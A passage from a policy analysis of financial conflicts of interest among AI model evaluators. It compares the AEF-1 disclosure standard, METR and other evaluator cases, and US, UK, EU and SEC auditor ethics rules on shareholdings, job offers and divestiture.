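People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after his first post and pointed him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of AEF-1's provisions on conflicts of interest.

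Under Section 2.2, the "system provider", meaning the developer of the system under test, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific disclosure items include a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator and whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". AEF-1 also appears to cover direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent, the relatives whom US auditing rules treat as immediate family.

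Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares, tests that developer's newest model. Her shares are a potential conflict, so her employer would have to disclose them. The quoted wording would not require her to sell them or leave the test, whereas Apollo's rule would remove her from it.

The quoted provisions set no dollar threshold, though the word "relevant" presumably lets an evaluator leave out a few hundred dollars of exposure through an index fund. They also don't specify whether Ruth's employer must give the amount. A report that mentioned "equity in the developer" would arguably meet the condition whether she had $20,000 or $2 million. Nor does the condition specify who must receive the disclosure. METR discloses in public reports, and this is the sensible reading of the condition because the developer usually knows about the shares already.

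The employment question includes the developer's direct competitors, unlike Apollo's recusal rule and Anthropic's condition on equity. However, it is limited to staff "working on the evaluation", so a chief executive who sets the budget and approves the report, but runs no tests, might not count.

The word "direct" could also exclude some large stakes. Investors often buy into private companies through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one investment. If Ruth's husband put $2 million into a vehicle that owned only Anthropic shares, he would gain or lose almost as much as a direct shareholder. But his stake would be indirect, so an evaluator who read the equity item literally could leave it out.

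None of the quoted provisions includes a penalty. AEF-1 words its conditions as statements that must be true of a finished evaluation, so an evaluation would not meet the standard if the evaluator hid a conflict. The evaluator would mainly lose credibility, and only if someone discovered the conflict. A published checklist makes discovery more likely. For example, Bak-Coleman could criticize METR's answers because METR had published them.

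### Former jobs, consulting and job offers

Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously" in the employment question. If Ruth left the developer on Friday and began testing its model on Monday, her employer could truthfully answer no. The same would be true for a consultant whose contract had just ended, or for someone with an unsigned job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

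Two people who had worked for OpenAI later contributed to Forum members' evaluations of the company or its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure in the *Frontier Risk Report*. That report assessed OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-authored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

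Neither example shows a current financial interest. A former employee may have sold her equity or never had any, and a consultant who has been paid has no remaining financial stake unless he hopes for more work. In the FDA data, consulting was not associated with more votes for the sponsor. If Ruth has kept her shares, AEF-1's general condition already requires her employer to disclose them. A question about past employment would still be worth adding, because it would remind the employer to check whether she has any. It would add very little burden, since a yes answer wouldn't stop anybody from working.

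Job offers are a much larger gap in AEF-1. Five months before it came out, Koivula and Tlaie named later employment at the assessed company as a risk to independence. A job offer can influence an evaluator more than a large shareholding, because the evaluator could lose the entire offer over a single report.

Suppose an evaluator earns $150,000 a year and owns no shares, and the developer is considering offering him a job at $600,000 a year plus $2 million in equity that vests over four years. If the share price stays the same, he would gain $3.8 million over those four years, made up of $1.8 million in extra salary ($450,000 a year) and the $2 million in equity. If he thinks a harsh report would cut his chance of getting the job from 90% to 70%, writing one would cost him $760,000 on average (20% of $3.8 million). Ruth would lose $100,000 if her report lowered the developer's value by 5%.

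Bak-Coleman found a real case in METR's assessment of Anthropic from 5 November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. The specific question did not cover the conflict, but Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks anyway, as the general condition requires.

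The timing made this a serious conflict. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. An employee who joins just before a listing may receive equity that soon becomes easy to sell. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It's hard to tell which result an evaluator who wanted the job would have preferred, since rapid progress might please investors but worry regulators. METR also acknowledged disagreements within its team, and one person may have had little influence on the estimate. Negotiating a job with a company while assessing it is still a bad idea. METR could have asked the evaluator to postpone the talks or leave the project.

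### Relatives, rivals and donors

Bak-Coleman accuses AEF-1 of having "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". The charge is only partly right for family finances. The wording on spouses covers Ruth's husband, but not a brother, a parent or a financially independent adult child. Some limit is reasonable, because evaluators can't be expected to know what every cousin owns. But they would know if a sibling had founded the company, and AEF-1 could add a question about any large stake that the evaluator knows a relative holds. Shares held by friends and colleagues don't make Ruth richer or poorer, so any bias in their favor comes from loyalty.

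He also points out that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under test but does not expressly bar control by one of its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that section. Under joint rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI evaluators could apply the same rule to individuals. Someone with OpenAI shares could explain to colleagues how a monitoring system works but could not vote on how dangerous Anthropic's model is.

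Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which signed an agreement to assess OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 wouldn't bar the assessment on that basis. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Employees who own Goodfire shares also have a personal interest, which a disclosure naming only Anthropic's stake would omit. Anthropic has invested in their company and OpenAI has reportedly considered buying it, so the value of their shares could depend on either developer's opinion of Goodfire.

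The complaint about donors is that AEF-1 lets them hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This mainly concerns the evaluator's budget, which gives individual staff a much weaker interest than their own shares would. The general condition on potential conflicts could cover a donor's stake, but only if the evaluator knows about it and considers it relevant. Public records may not help. The tax filing of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, names hundreds of listed stocks but lists private investments only under generic categories, according to Protos. An evaluator would have to ask its large donors directly and date their answers, because a stake's value can change quickly. Forbes valued Moskovitz's donated Anthropic stake at $500 million in November 2025, but the top of its later estimate comes to about $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

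### An evaluator who gives his shares to his sister

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented case about the Raggedy Ann and Andy dolls. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave away. Andy also worries that a bad report would mean no further evaluations. He writes a favorable one and takes the job.

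Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The table compares Andy's conflicts with the wording he quotes.

| Andy's situation | Under the specific wording | Under the general condition |
|---|---|---|
| His sister owns his former shares | He owns none, and she is neither a spouse nor a dependent | Must disclose |
| His father invested in the company | A wealthy father is not a dependent | Must disclose |
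| His father's charity funds the evaluator | The charity is not the developer under test | Should disclose |
| His sister has offered him a job | He doesn't work there yet | Must disclose |
| He wants to test future models | No quoted question covers it | Unclear, since nearly every evaluator wants this |

The claim therefore holds for the specific wording. The best defense of AEF-1 is its general condition. Nobody could honestly deny that a job offer from the developer is a potential conflict, so an honest Andy would have to disclose it, along with his relatives' stakes. Specific questions still matter because people tend to report only what a form requires, as the FDA's committee members did when they almost stopped naming competitors. Andy could answer no to every specific question, feel that he had been truthful, and never consider the general condition.

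The gift of shares is less straightforward than the job offer. If Andy really gave them up, he loses nothing when the price falls. But his sister would lose money, and she might return the shares one day. If they have even an informal understanding that she will, he still has a financial interest. He may also inherit part of his father's stake. A good divestment rule would require evaluators to sell to an unrelated buyer or donate to a charity they don't control, and to confirm that they have no agreement to get the shares back.

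Adding questions to the checklist would not fully solve the problem, because some conflicts are too large for disclosure to be enough. If Andy disclosed everything on the first page, readers would be right to ignore his verdict, but under the quoted wording he would have met the condition on conflicts and could go on running the test. AEF-1 could require recusal for anyone who has a job offer from the developer, owns its shares or has a close relative with a large stake in it.

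Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is far longer than the one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and that it cites almost none of the existing research on conflicts of interest. By his count, roughly a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. The objection to length is weak, since AEF-1 also covers control over the evaluator. The objection about missing research is stronger, because medical journals dealt with past employment and consulting long before AI evaluators had to, and the Forum could have borrowed their questions on both.

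### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect evaluators to disclose

According to Reuters, OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and should disclose methods and conflicts. OpenAI also said that assessors should control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. Reuters didn't specify in its summary whether "conflicts" includes shares held by staff, though it presumably does.

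OpenAI's position applies to developers as well as assessors. OpenAI knows which evaluators it is trying to hire and has records of who holds its shares directly. It could publish the number of assessors in each group without naming anyone, so that readers wouldn't have to rely entirely on what evaluators report about themselves.

Anthropic's published condition that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity" in the company they evaluate is stricter than AEF-1 on that point. If it applies to individuals, Ruth could satisfy AEF-1 by disclosing her Anthropic shares but still wouldn't meet Anthropic's condition.

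Reuters' account of the developers' contract terms doesn't mention AEF-1, and neither does UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. This is only weak evidence that the contracts don't refer to it, because news reports leave out most of a contract. Developers could easily add a term requiring evaluators to complete and publish the checklist.

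The Forum has also asked developers for more than AEF-1's general condition requires. Its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". Mitigation could mean recusal or selling shares, though the letter's minimum conditions on independence concern organizations rather than individual shareholders. The Forum also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This resembles the second opinion suggested by the coin-jar research, and it would work only if at least one evaluator had no stake.

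Publication terms could hinder the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to working with it. If a tester at one of these evaluators were negotiating a job with Anthropic, the company would have a say over the report that should disclose those talks. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a developer might argue that its hiring talks are confidential. A short clause giving evaluators the right to disclose their staff's shares, job talks and other financial interests without anyone's permission could prevent this.

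## Ethics rules for staff of government testing institutes

The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company broke no law, and AEF-1 called only for disclosure, but the same conduct at CAISI could have been a crime. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, so its staff are federal employees and come under the same ethics rules as the rest of the executive branch. By November 2026 it had a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

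### The criminal law on conflicts of interest

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code forbids federal employees to work on certain matters in which they have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, lists whose interests count in *18 U.S.C. § 208*. They are the employee's own interests and those of:

- her spouse and minor children
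- her general partner in a business
- any organization where she is an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee
- anyone with whom she is negotiating a future job, or has already arranged one.

If Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares, worked at CAISI, her husband's equity would count as hers. Shares owned by her brother, her adult daughter or a partner she hadn't married would not.

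The law applies only if an employee takes part "personally and substantially". Running a test, advising on it or directing the people who run it would normally qualify, but booking the meeting room would not.

The restriction applies only if Ruth is also working on a "particular matter", which part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines as one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. A test of one developer's unreleased model clearly qualifies. A testing standard for the handful of companies that train the most capable models probably does too. A national plan for teaching schoolchildren about AI does not, because it affects too many kinds of people and businesses, so Ruth could work on it whatever she owned.

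Finally, the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. OGE requires a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss. The effect can be delayed and of any size, but it doesn't count if it is purely speculative or reaches the company only through the general economy.

This last condition is the hardest to apply to CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. A defense lawyer could therefore argue that a CAISI test has no direct effect on anyone's shares, so the criminal law does not apply to the tester. That argument is weaker when a developer has agreed to wait for the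 results before releasing a model, or when officials ask for them before deciding whether to allow the release.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2014), which the Office of Government Ethics updated in 2024, contains a separate rule on impartiality. If an employee worked within the past year for a company that is a party to a matter, she must consider whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. If so, she must stay out of the matter unless her agency authorizes her to take part. The rule applies even if she has sold all her shares, and it also covers the finances of anyone in her household, including an unmarried partner. A breach is a disciplinary matter, not a crime.

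Under section 208, prosecutors must prove that Ruth knew about the interest, but not that the shares biased her work or that she made any money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if she broke the law willfully, and a court can add a fine. The government can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation (before adjustments for inflation) or the amount she was paid for the forbidden conduct, whichever is greater.

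Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that compiles federal court records, showed two in fiscal year 2026 as of August. This could mean that most employees comply or that violators aren't caught. The law probably influences employees mainly through agency ethics officials, who tell new employees what to avoid. An employee who gives an ethics official all the relevant facts and follows the advice is unlikely to be prosecuted, which gives employees good reason to mention a doubtful holding.

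### Small holdings that the rules exempt

Read literally, section 208 would disqualify anyone with a few dollars at stake, so OGE has exempted some small holdings. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit for shares from $5,000 to $15,000. The limits below apply to the combined holdings of the employee and their spouse and minor children.

| Holding | Matter | Limit |
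|---|---|---|
| Diversified mutual fund | Any | None |
| Funds that concentrate on one industry | Affects companies in that industry | $50,000 across all such funds |
| Publicly traded shares | The company is a party | $15,000 across all affected parties |
| Publicly traded shares | The company is affected but is not a party | $25,000 across all such companies |
| Publicly traded shares | A general policy affecting the industry | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
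| Shares in a private company | Any | No exemption for small holdings |

A tester with an ordinary index fund can therefore ignore the small stake in OpenAI she owns through Microsoft. If she has $60,000 in a fund that invests only in AI companies, she is over the limit for industry funds and would need to sell part of it or stay out of matters that affect the fund's holdings.

The fourth row shows that federal law can treat a stake in a competitor as a conflict. If a CAISI test of Anthropic's model would directly and predictably affect the value of Alphabet, an employee with $30,000 in Alphabet shares would have to stay out of the test. Apollo's recusal rule and Anthropic's condition on equity cover only the company under evaluation.

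The last row matters most for people who come from developers. A tester who owns a single $200 share in a private developer has no exemption, while a colleague could own $15,000 of a listed developer's shares and test its models. The larger holding seems the greater temptation, but the rule is probably stricter for private shares because they may have no public price and may be hard to sell quickly.

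### Disclosure forms, waivers and tax deferral

Most CAISI testers with a say in assessments probably have to file OGE Form 450, a financial disclosure form that the public can't see. They must list assets worth more than $1,000, including those of a spouse and dependent children, but don't have to state the value. An ethics official reviewing the form could see that a tester owned shares in a developer but would have to ask whether they were worth $20,000 or $2 million.

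Senior officials instead file a public form, OGE Form 278e, which lists values in bands. Ruth's stake would fall in the band from $1,000,001 to $5,000,000. A band is less precise than an exact figure, but more informative than anything Barnes or Karnofsky published about their own or a spouse's holdings. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly falsifying a public report or failing to file one was $75,540 in January 2025, according to the Office of Government Ethics (2025).

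New employees normally have 30 days to file either form, but Section 208 applies from the first day. An employee who starts testing before anyone has reviewed her holdings therefore risks violating it.

To get a waiver, an employee must disclose her interest in full. The official who appointed her must then decide in writing, before she takes part, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. The official considers the value of the holding, its share of her wealth, the importance of her role and how much the agency needs her. A waiver for $2 million in shares would be hard to defend if Ruth led the testing of that developer's models. A waiver for a leftover $5,000 in private shares would be much easier to defend, and could fix the odd result in the table.

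The public can request a copy of a waiver. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who questioned METR's independence, remained a venture investor while in government. He received waivers in 2025 for matters involving cryptocurrency and AI. Critics could argue about his investments because the White House had put its reasoning in writing.

An employee who has to sell can ask OGE for a certificate of divestiture, which defers the capital gains tax. Suppose Ruth's shares had a cost basis of $200,000 and she sells them for $2 million. Her gain is $1.8 million, and federal tax at 23.8% would be $428,400. If she has a certificate and reinvests the full $2 million in US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days, she pays none of that tax until she sells the new investments.

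An employee must have a certificate of divestiture before she sells her shares. Certificates aren't available to special government employees, a category for temporary advisers who work no more than 130 days a year. A certificate also defers tax only on capital gains. Many private companies give employees stock units that are taxed as wages when the company goes public, and a certificate can't defer that tax.

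### A new tester at CAISI with $2 million in shares

Suppose CAISI hires Ruth from a developer that is still private, and she holds $2 million of its vested shares. On her first day she can't test the developer's models, and no small-holding exemption applies. She may also have to avoid testing competitors' models if the results would directly affect the value of her shares. These restrictions might leave her with very little work, unlike an ordinary office worker with the same holding.

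The federal standards of conduct allow CAISI to order an employee to sell her shares if her recusals would keep her from doing her job properly, or if no colleague could readily take over. She would normally have up to 90 days, though the agency can allow more time in cases of unusual hardship. That is plenty of time to sell Microsoft shares, but a private developer might not hold a tender offer in that period.

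She can't bypass the developer by finding a buyer herself. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that it would treat sales through unapproved platforms as void, and OpenAI has long had similar restrictions, according to Mint's *Claude-maker Anthropic halves list of unauthorised share trading platforms after investor concerns*. If her sale were void, she would still have the conflict of interest.

Even an approved sale may cover only part of her stake. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback open to current and former employees with at least two years at Anthropic. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million. On those terms Ruth could sell $400,000 of her stake and keep $1.6 million. Her work as a tester would be almost as restricted as before, so CAISI would have to give her other work until the next sale.

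Selling could also be very expensive. The buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The company ended its first day on the Nasdaq in November 2026 worth $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Shares sold for $400,000 in the buyback would have been worth over $8 million by then, ignoring any dilution from new shares. A certificate of divestiture defers tax but doesn't compensate for a missed rise in price. Some good candidates will refuse a government job on those terms, and a sale requirement can't entirely prevent that.

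Suppose the developer has just gone public. Ruth may have to wait for a lock-up to end before she can sell her shares through a broker, and until then she is in much the same position as before. After that, the exemption would let her test the developer's models while keeping up to $15,000 of its stock, or 75 shares at $200. She would be wiser to sell all her shares, because if the price rose to $201, those 75 would be worth $15,075 and the exemption would no longer apply.

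A CAISI employee who worked at an AI developer within the past year would be subject to the impartiality rule even if she no longer held shares in the company. CAISI could still authorize her to test the developer's models, and might want to if nobody else understood them as well.

A promise to donate equity wouldn't remove a CAISI employee's financial interest in it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, still holds equity in OpenAI and has committed to donating its full value to AI safety organizations, The Standard reports. If someone in his position joined CAISI, the equity would remain a financial interest until they had donated all of it. Barnes's binding pledge to donate 80% of her OpenAI equity wouldn't have been enough either, because she kept the other 20%.

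The developer also couldn't pay Ruth for her time in government. Section 209, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), generally forbids outsiders to supplement a federal employee's salary. If the developer let her equity keep vesting as a reward for working at CAISI, both she and the developer could be breaking the law. Section 209 treats equity she had already earned for past work differently, but section 208 still applies to it.

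### Former developer staff at CAISI

Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety. He joined its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Before his appointment, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to him because of his links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly. They objected to his beliefs and associates, not to OpenAI equity. He left OpenAI in 2021 and might have held some of its profit participation units, but his past employment doesn't show that he still held any when he joined the government.

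Collin Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that unnamed officials said nobody had told them about the appointment. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) instead reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

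Goldman doesn't mention whether Burns owned shares in either company. If he did, recusal from both would have kept him out of much of CAISI's work. The public would probably have learned about any shares from his disclosure form, but he was removed after four days, well before the 30-day filing deadline. We therefore can't tell from his removal how CAISI handles equity. His case shows that someone can lose the job for political reasons because of a former employer, which selling shares would not have prevented.

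Staff also leave the institute for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, stepped down in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to Goldman. Nothing in that account suggests that she discussed the job while in office. If she had, section 208 would have barred her from working on matters affecting Anthropic's finances, and as a senior official she would have had to notify her ethics office of the negotiations within three business days.

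Outsiders now have fewer ways to see who worked on a CAISI assessment. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by November the center had no permanent leader and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Section 208 also covers White House employees who shape CAISI's findings, but not the president or vice president.

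### Agencies that forbid holdings

Section 208 lets employees keep their shares as long as they do not take part in work that could affect the shares' value. Some agencies forbid employees from owning such shares at all.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies whose securities its covered employees, their spouses, and their minor children may not own. The list includes operators of nuclear power plants and makers of reactors. The rule is easy to follow because employees can check their holdings against the list and don't have to predict whether a future inspection will affect a share price.

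The Food and Drug Administration instead defines a category of "significantly regulated organizations", which usually covers companies that get at least 10% of their sales from products the FDA regulates. Employees who must file a disclosure form, along with their spouses and minor children, generally can't hold a financial interest in these companies. Lower-level employees who don't file a form may hold small amounts. The rule also exempts pensions and some other employment benefits, which shows that a ban needs careful provisions for staff who used to work in the industry.

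The FDA's ban doesn't cover most outside experts on its advisory committees, who serve as special government employees. They can hold shares within other limits, which is why researchers could study how committee members with shares voted. An FDA employee who reviewed the same drug would normally have had to sell their shares.

An agency ban also overrides OGE's exemptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* gives the example of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator that forbids certain employees to own stock in commercial banks. If one of them buys $2,000 of bank stock anyway, the $15,000 exemption doesn't cover her work on a matter affecting that bank, and taking part in it could break the criminal law.

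Neither CAISI nor NIST appears to have a list of companies whose shares staff may not own. One explanation is that CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and isn't a regulator. A ban on AI shares would also make little sense for NIST's thousands of other employees, who work on subjects such as atomic clocks and building materials. But CAISI is small and deals with few developers, so a list for its own staff would be short. Several proposals would apply rules like the NRC's to AI evaluators.

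In the meantime, CAISI can restrict individual employees under the general standards of conduct. That lets it treat Ruth differently from a colleague who writes guidance on computer chips. But outsiders can't see which employees, if any, it has ordered to sell.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Britain had to deal with an evaluator's shareholdings before its testing institute existed. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a budget of £100 million and became AISI that November. Hogarth had written in the Financial Times in April that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. His investments included Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. He was also a partner at and co-founder of the venture capital firm Plural.

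The government said that Hogarth had agreed to several measures to manage conflicts of interest during his appointment, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots) or tools to make such models safe.

The commitment covered Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, so Hogarth couldn't keep a stake in one developer while overseeing tests of another. Including safety tools was also sensible, because the taskforce could create demand for them by recommending more testing.

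However, the wording left out chip makers and companies that build products on foundation models, and "personal" holdings wouldn't obviously include investments made by Plural. Partners in a venture firm usually receive part of its profits, so a partner can gain from a start-up's success without personally owning shares in it. Other measures may have dealt with this, but the public summary of the commitment didn't explain how.

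The disclosure was also incomplete. The public knew Hogarth was an investor and had agreed to sell certain holdings. But the summary gave no amounts, sale dates or list of companies, so readers couldn't tell when he had completed the sales or whether Anthropic had needed to approve a buyer. A short notice after the final sale would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

Hogarth's case shows that a government can recruit someone with many investments without letting him keep them all. It is less useful as a model for hiring engineers, because an engineer who used to work for an AI developer may have most of her wealth in that company, while an investor with 50 start-ups can sell a few and still be well diversified.

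### Civil service rules at AISI

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its permanent staff are civil servants. Under the Civil Service Management Code, they must tell their department about shareholdings that they could benefit through their official position, including any they know their spouse, partner or children hold. They must then follow the department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing the shares.

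The code also bars civil servants from taking part in any decision that could affect the value of their private investments. As written, this rule is wider than section 208, because it has no $15,000 exemption and isn't limited to a "particular matter". Departments have to use some judgment in applying it, since a literal reading would bar anyone with a pension from working on economic policy. A breach would normally lead to discipline rather than prosecution, though corruption and insider dealing are separate crimes.

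If Ruth joined AISI, DSIT could tell her to sell her $2 million in shares, keep her off that developer's models, or keep her off them until she could sell. The British rules give officials more discretion than the American ones, so Ruth would find it harder to predict their decision. Britain also appears to have no equivalent of the American certificate of divestiture, so a forced sale could leave her with an immediate tax bill.

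Secondees need more attention than permanent staff. A secondee works for AISI temporarily but usually remains an employee of another organization, which may keep paying her. If that organization were a developer, her equity might continue to vest while she tested its models or a competitor's, and she would return to the developer afterwards, so selling her vested shares would remove only part of the conflict. Secondees normally have to follow civil service standards of conduct during the placement, but the simplest solution is for AISI not to take them from developers for testing work. A secondee from a university raises far fewer problems, provided she doesn't own developer shares.

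AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. This makes it easier for AISI to find someone else to run a test when a former developer employee has to recuse themselves. Some of AISI's senior staff have worked at developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to work on governance at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Someone with both roles has to consider her finances in each, because a policy recommendation can affect a developer's value as much as a test result can.

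The public can see little of how these rules work. Government departments publish some interests of their board members and information about senior officials' paid outside work. They don't routinely publish ordinary civil servants' shareholdings or how many staff they have told to sell shares. DSIT could at least publish that number for AISI.

### The European Union's scientific panel and AI Office

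The EU applies different ethics rules to outside experts and to its own employees. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts helps the European Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. Panel members can warn the Commission about dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations.

Each expert must be independent of "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The Act sets no monetary limit on shareholdings. Read strictly, the phrase could exclude anyone with an index fund, because thousands of companies provide AI systems. The Commission therefore has to decide how large an interest must be to disqualify an expert. Ruth's $2 million in one developer would surely disqualify her, even if the panel asked her to evaluate only competitors' models, because the condition applies to all providers.

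The Act also requires every expert to make a public declaration of interests. Developers, journalists and rival experts can then point out anything that officials missed. The declaration works best if the form asks for the kind and approximate size of each holding. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

The EU's Staff Regulations cover AI Office employees and also largely apply to temporary and contract staff. Before hiring someone, the Commission must check whether the candidate has a personal interest that could impair their independence. Employees may not handle a matter in which they have such an interest, including a family or financial one. They must report the conflict, and the Commission can reassign the work.

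Article 11a of those regulations also bars an official from keeping or acquiring an interest in a company under the institution's authority, or one that deals with the institution, if the interest is of a kind or size that might impair her independence. The Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so the rule covers a large stake in one of them. Ruth would probably have to sell her shares, while a colleague with a few hundred euros in the same company could keep hers. Unlike the NRC's list, the rule doesn't specify exactly which holdings are barred, so an employee whose stake is between those two sizes has to ask whether she may keep it.

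The Staff Regulations don't require an ordinary employee's declaration to be public, so an AI Office employee can choose the evaluators, read their report and recommend a fine while disclosing her interests only to the Commission. A panel member has to publish her interests even if she advises on only one evaluation.

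## How financial auditors are barred from owning shares in their clients

An American auditor may not own any shares in a company she audits, whereas an EU official who owns shares in an AI developer may keep them if her stake is small enough. Companies that sell shares to the US public must publish yearly financial statements and pay an outside accounting firm to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, accepts the check only if the firm is independent of its client. Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, sets the conditions for independence.

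### Direct and indirect investments

Under the general standard in the SEC's Rule 2-01, a firm is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge the client impartially. The rule also lists specific prohibitions for common situations, so that the SEC doesn't have to argue about the facts each time. One of them forbids any "direct investment" in an audit client, including stocks, bonds, notes and options. It has no minimum, so owning even a single $200 share breaks the rule.

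An indirect investment breaks the rule only if it is material, meaning large enough to matter. The rule sets no general percentage for materiality, but it exempts most ordinary fund holdings. An auditor may own part of a diversified mutual fund that invests in her client, as long as she, her family and the other people the rule covers together own no more than 5% of the fund.

An investment that an auditor holds through an intermediary counts as direct if she controls the intermediary or helps choose its investments. It also counts as direct if the intermediary isn't a diversified fund and has at least 20% of its investments in the client. A special-purpose vehicle that owns only Anthropic shares would therefore count as a direct investment, but an evaluator who read AEF-1's equity question literally could leave it out.

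### Who counts as a covered person

The ban applies to the accounting firm itself, to four groups of "covered persons" within it, and to their immediate families. The SEC defines the groups as:

- the engagement team, which includes colleagues who advise the team on technical questions
- the chain of command, meaning everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, as well as anyone who checks its quality or recommends the lead partner's pay
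- partners and managers who do ten or more hours of other work for the client
- all other partners in the office where the lead partner mainly works.

A junior accountant in another city who has nothing to do with the client can own up to 5% of it, as long as she doesn't control it. A partner in the same office as the lead partner can't own any shares, even if he has never worked for that client, presumably because the two partners share profits and see each other every day.

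Immediate family means a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" or a dependent, and their shares count as the auditor's own. Parents, siblings and grown children are "close family". Their shares count against the auditor only if the relatives control the client or have reported owning more than 5% of its stock. A covered person's close relative also can't prepare the client's accounts or oversee its financial reporting.

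The ban covers the whole engagement and the period under audit. However, staff who own shares in a new client can comply by selling them before the firm signs the contract or starts work, whichever comes first. Someone who inherits shares has up to 30 days to dispose of them after learning about them and becoming free to sell.

The international code of ethics for accountants, on which many countries base their own rules, also bans direct and material indirect interests. It relies more on judgment for other relatives. If an auditor knows that her brother owns shares in the client, her firm must assess the threat to her independence and may have to take her off the audit, even if he owns far less than 5%. The code is looser than the SEC's rules on investment vehicles. It treats a passive investor's stake in a vehicle that owns only Anthropic shares as an indirect interest, and forbids the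 stake only if it is material.

### How accounting firms check what their staff own

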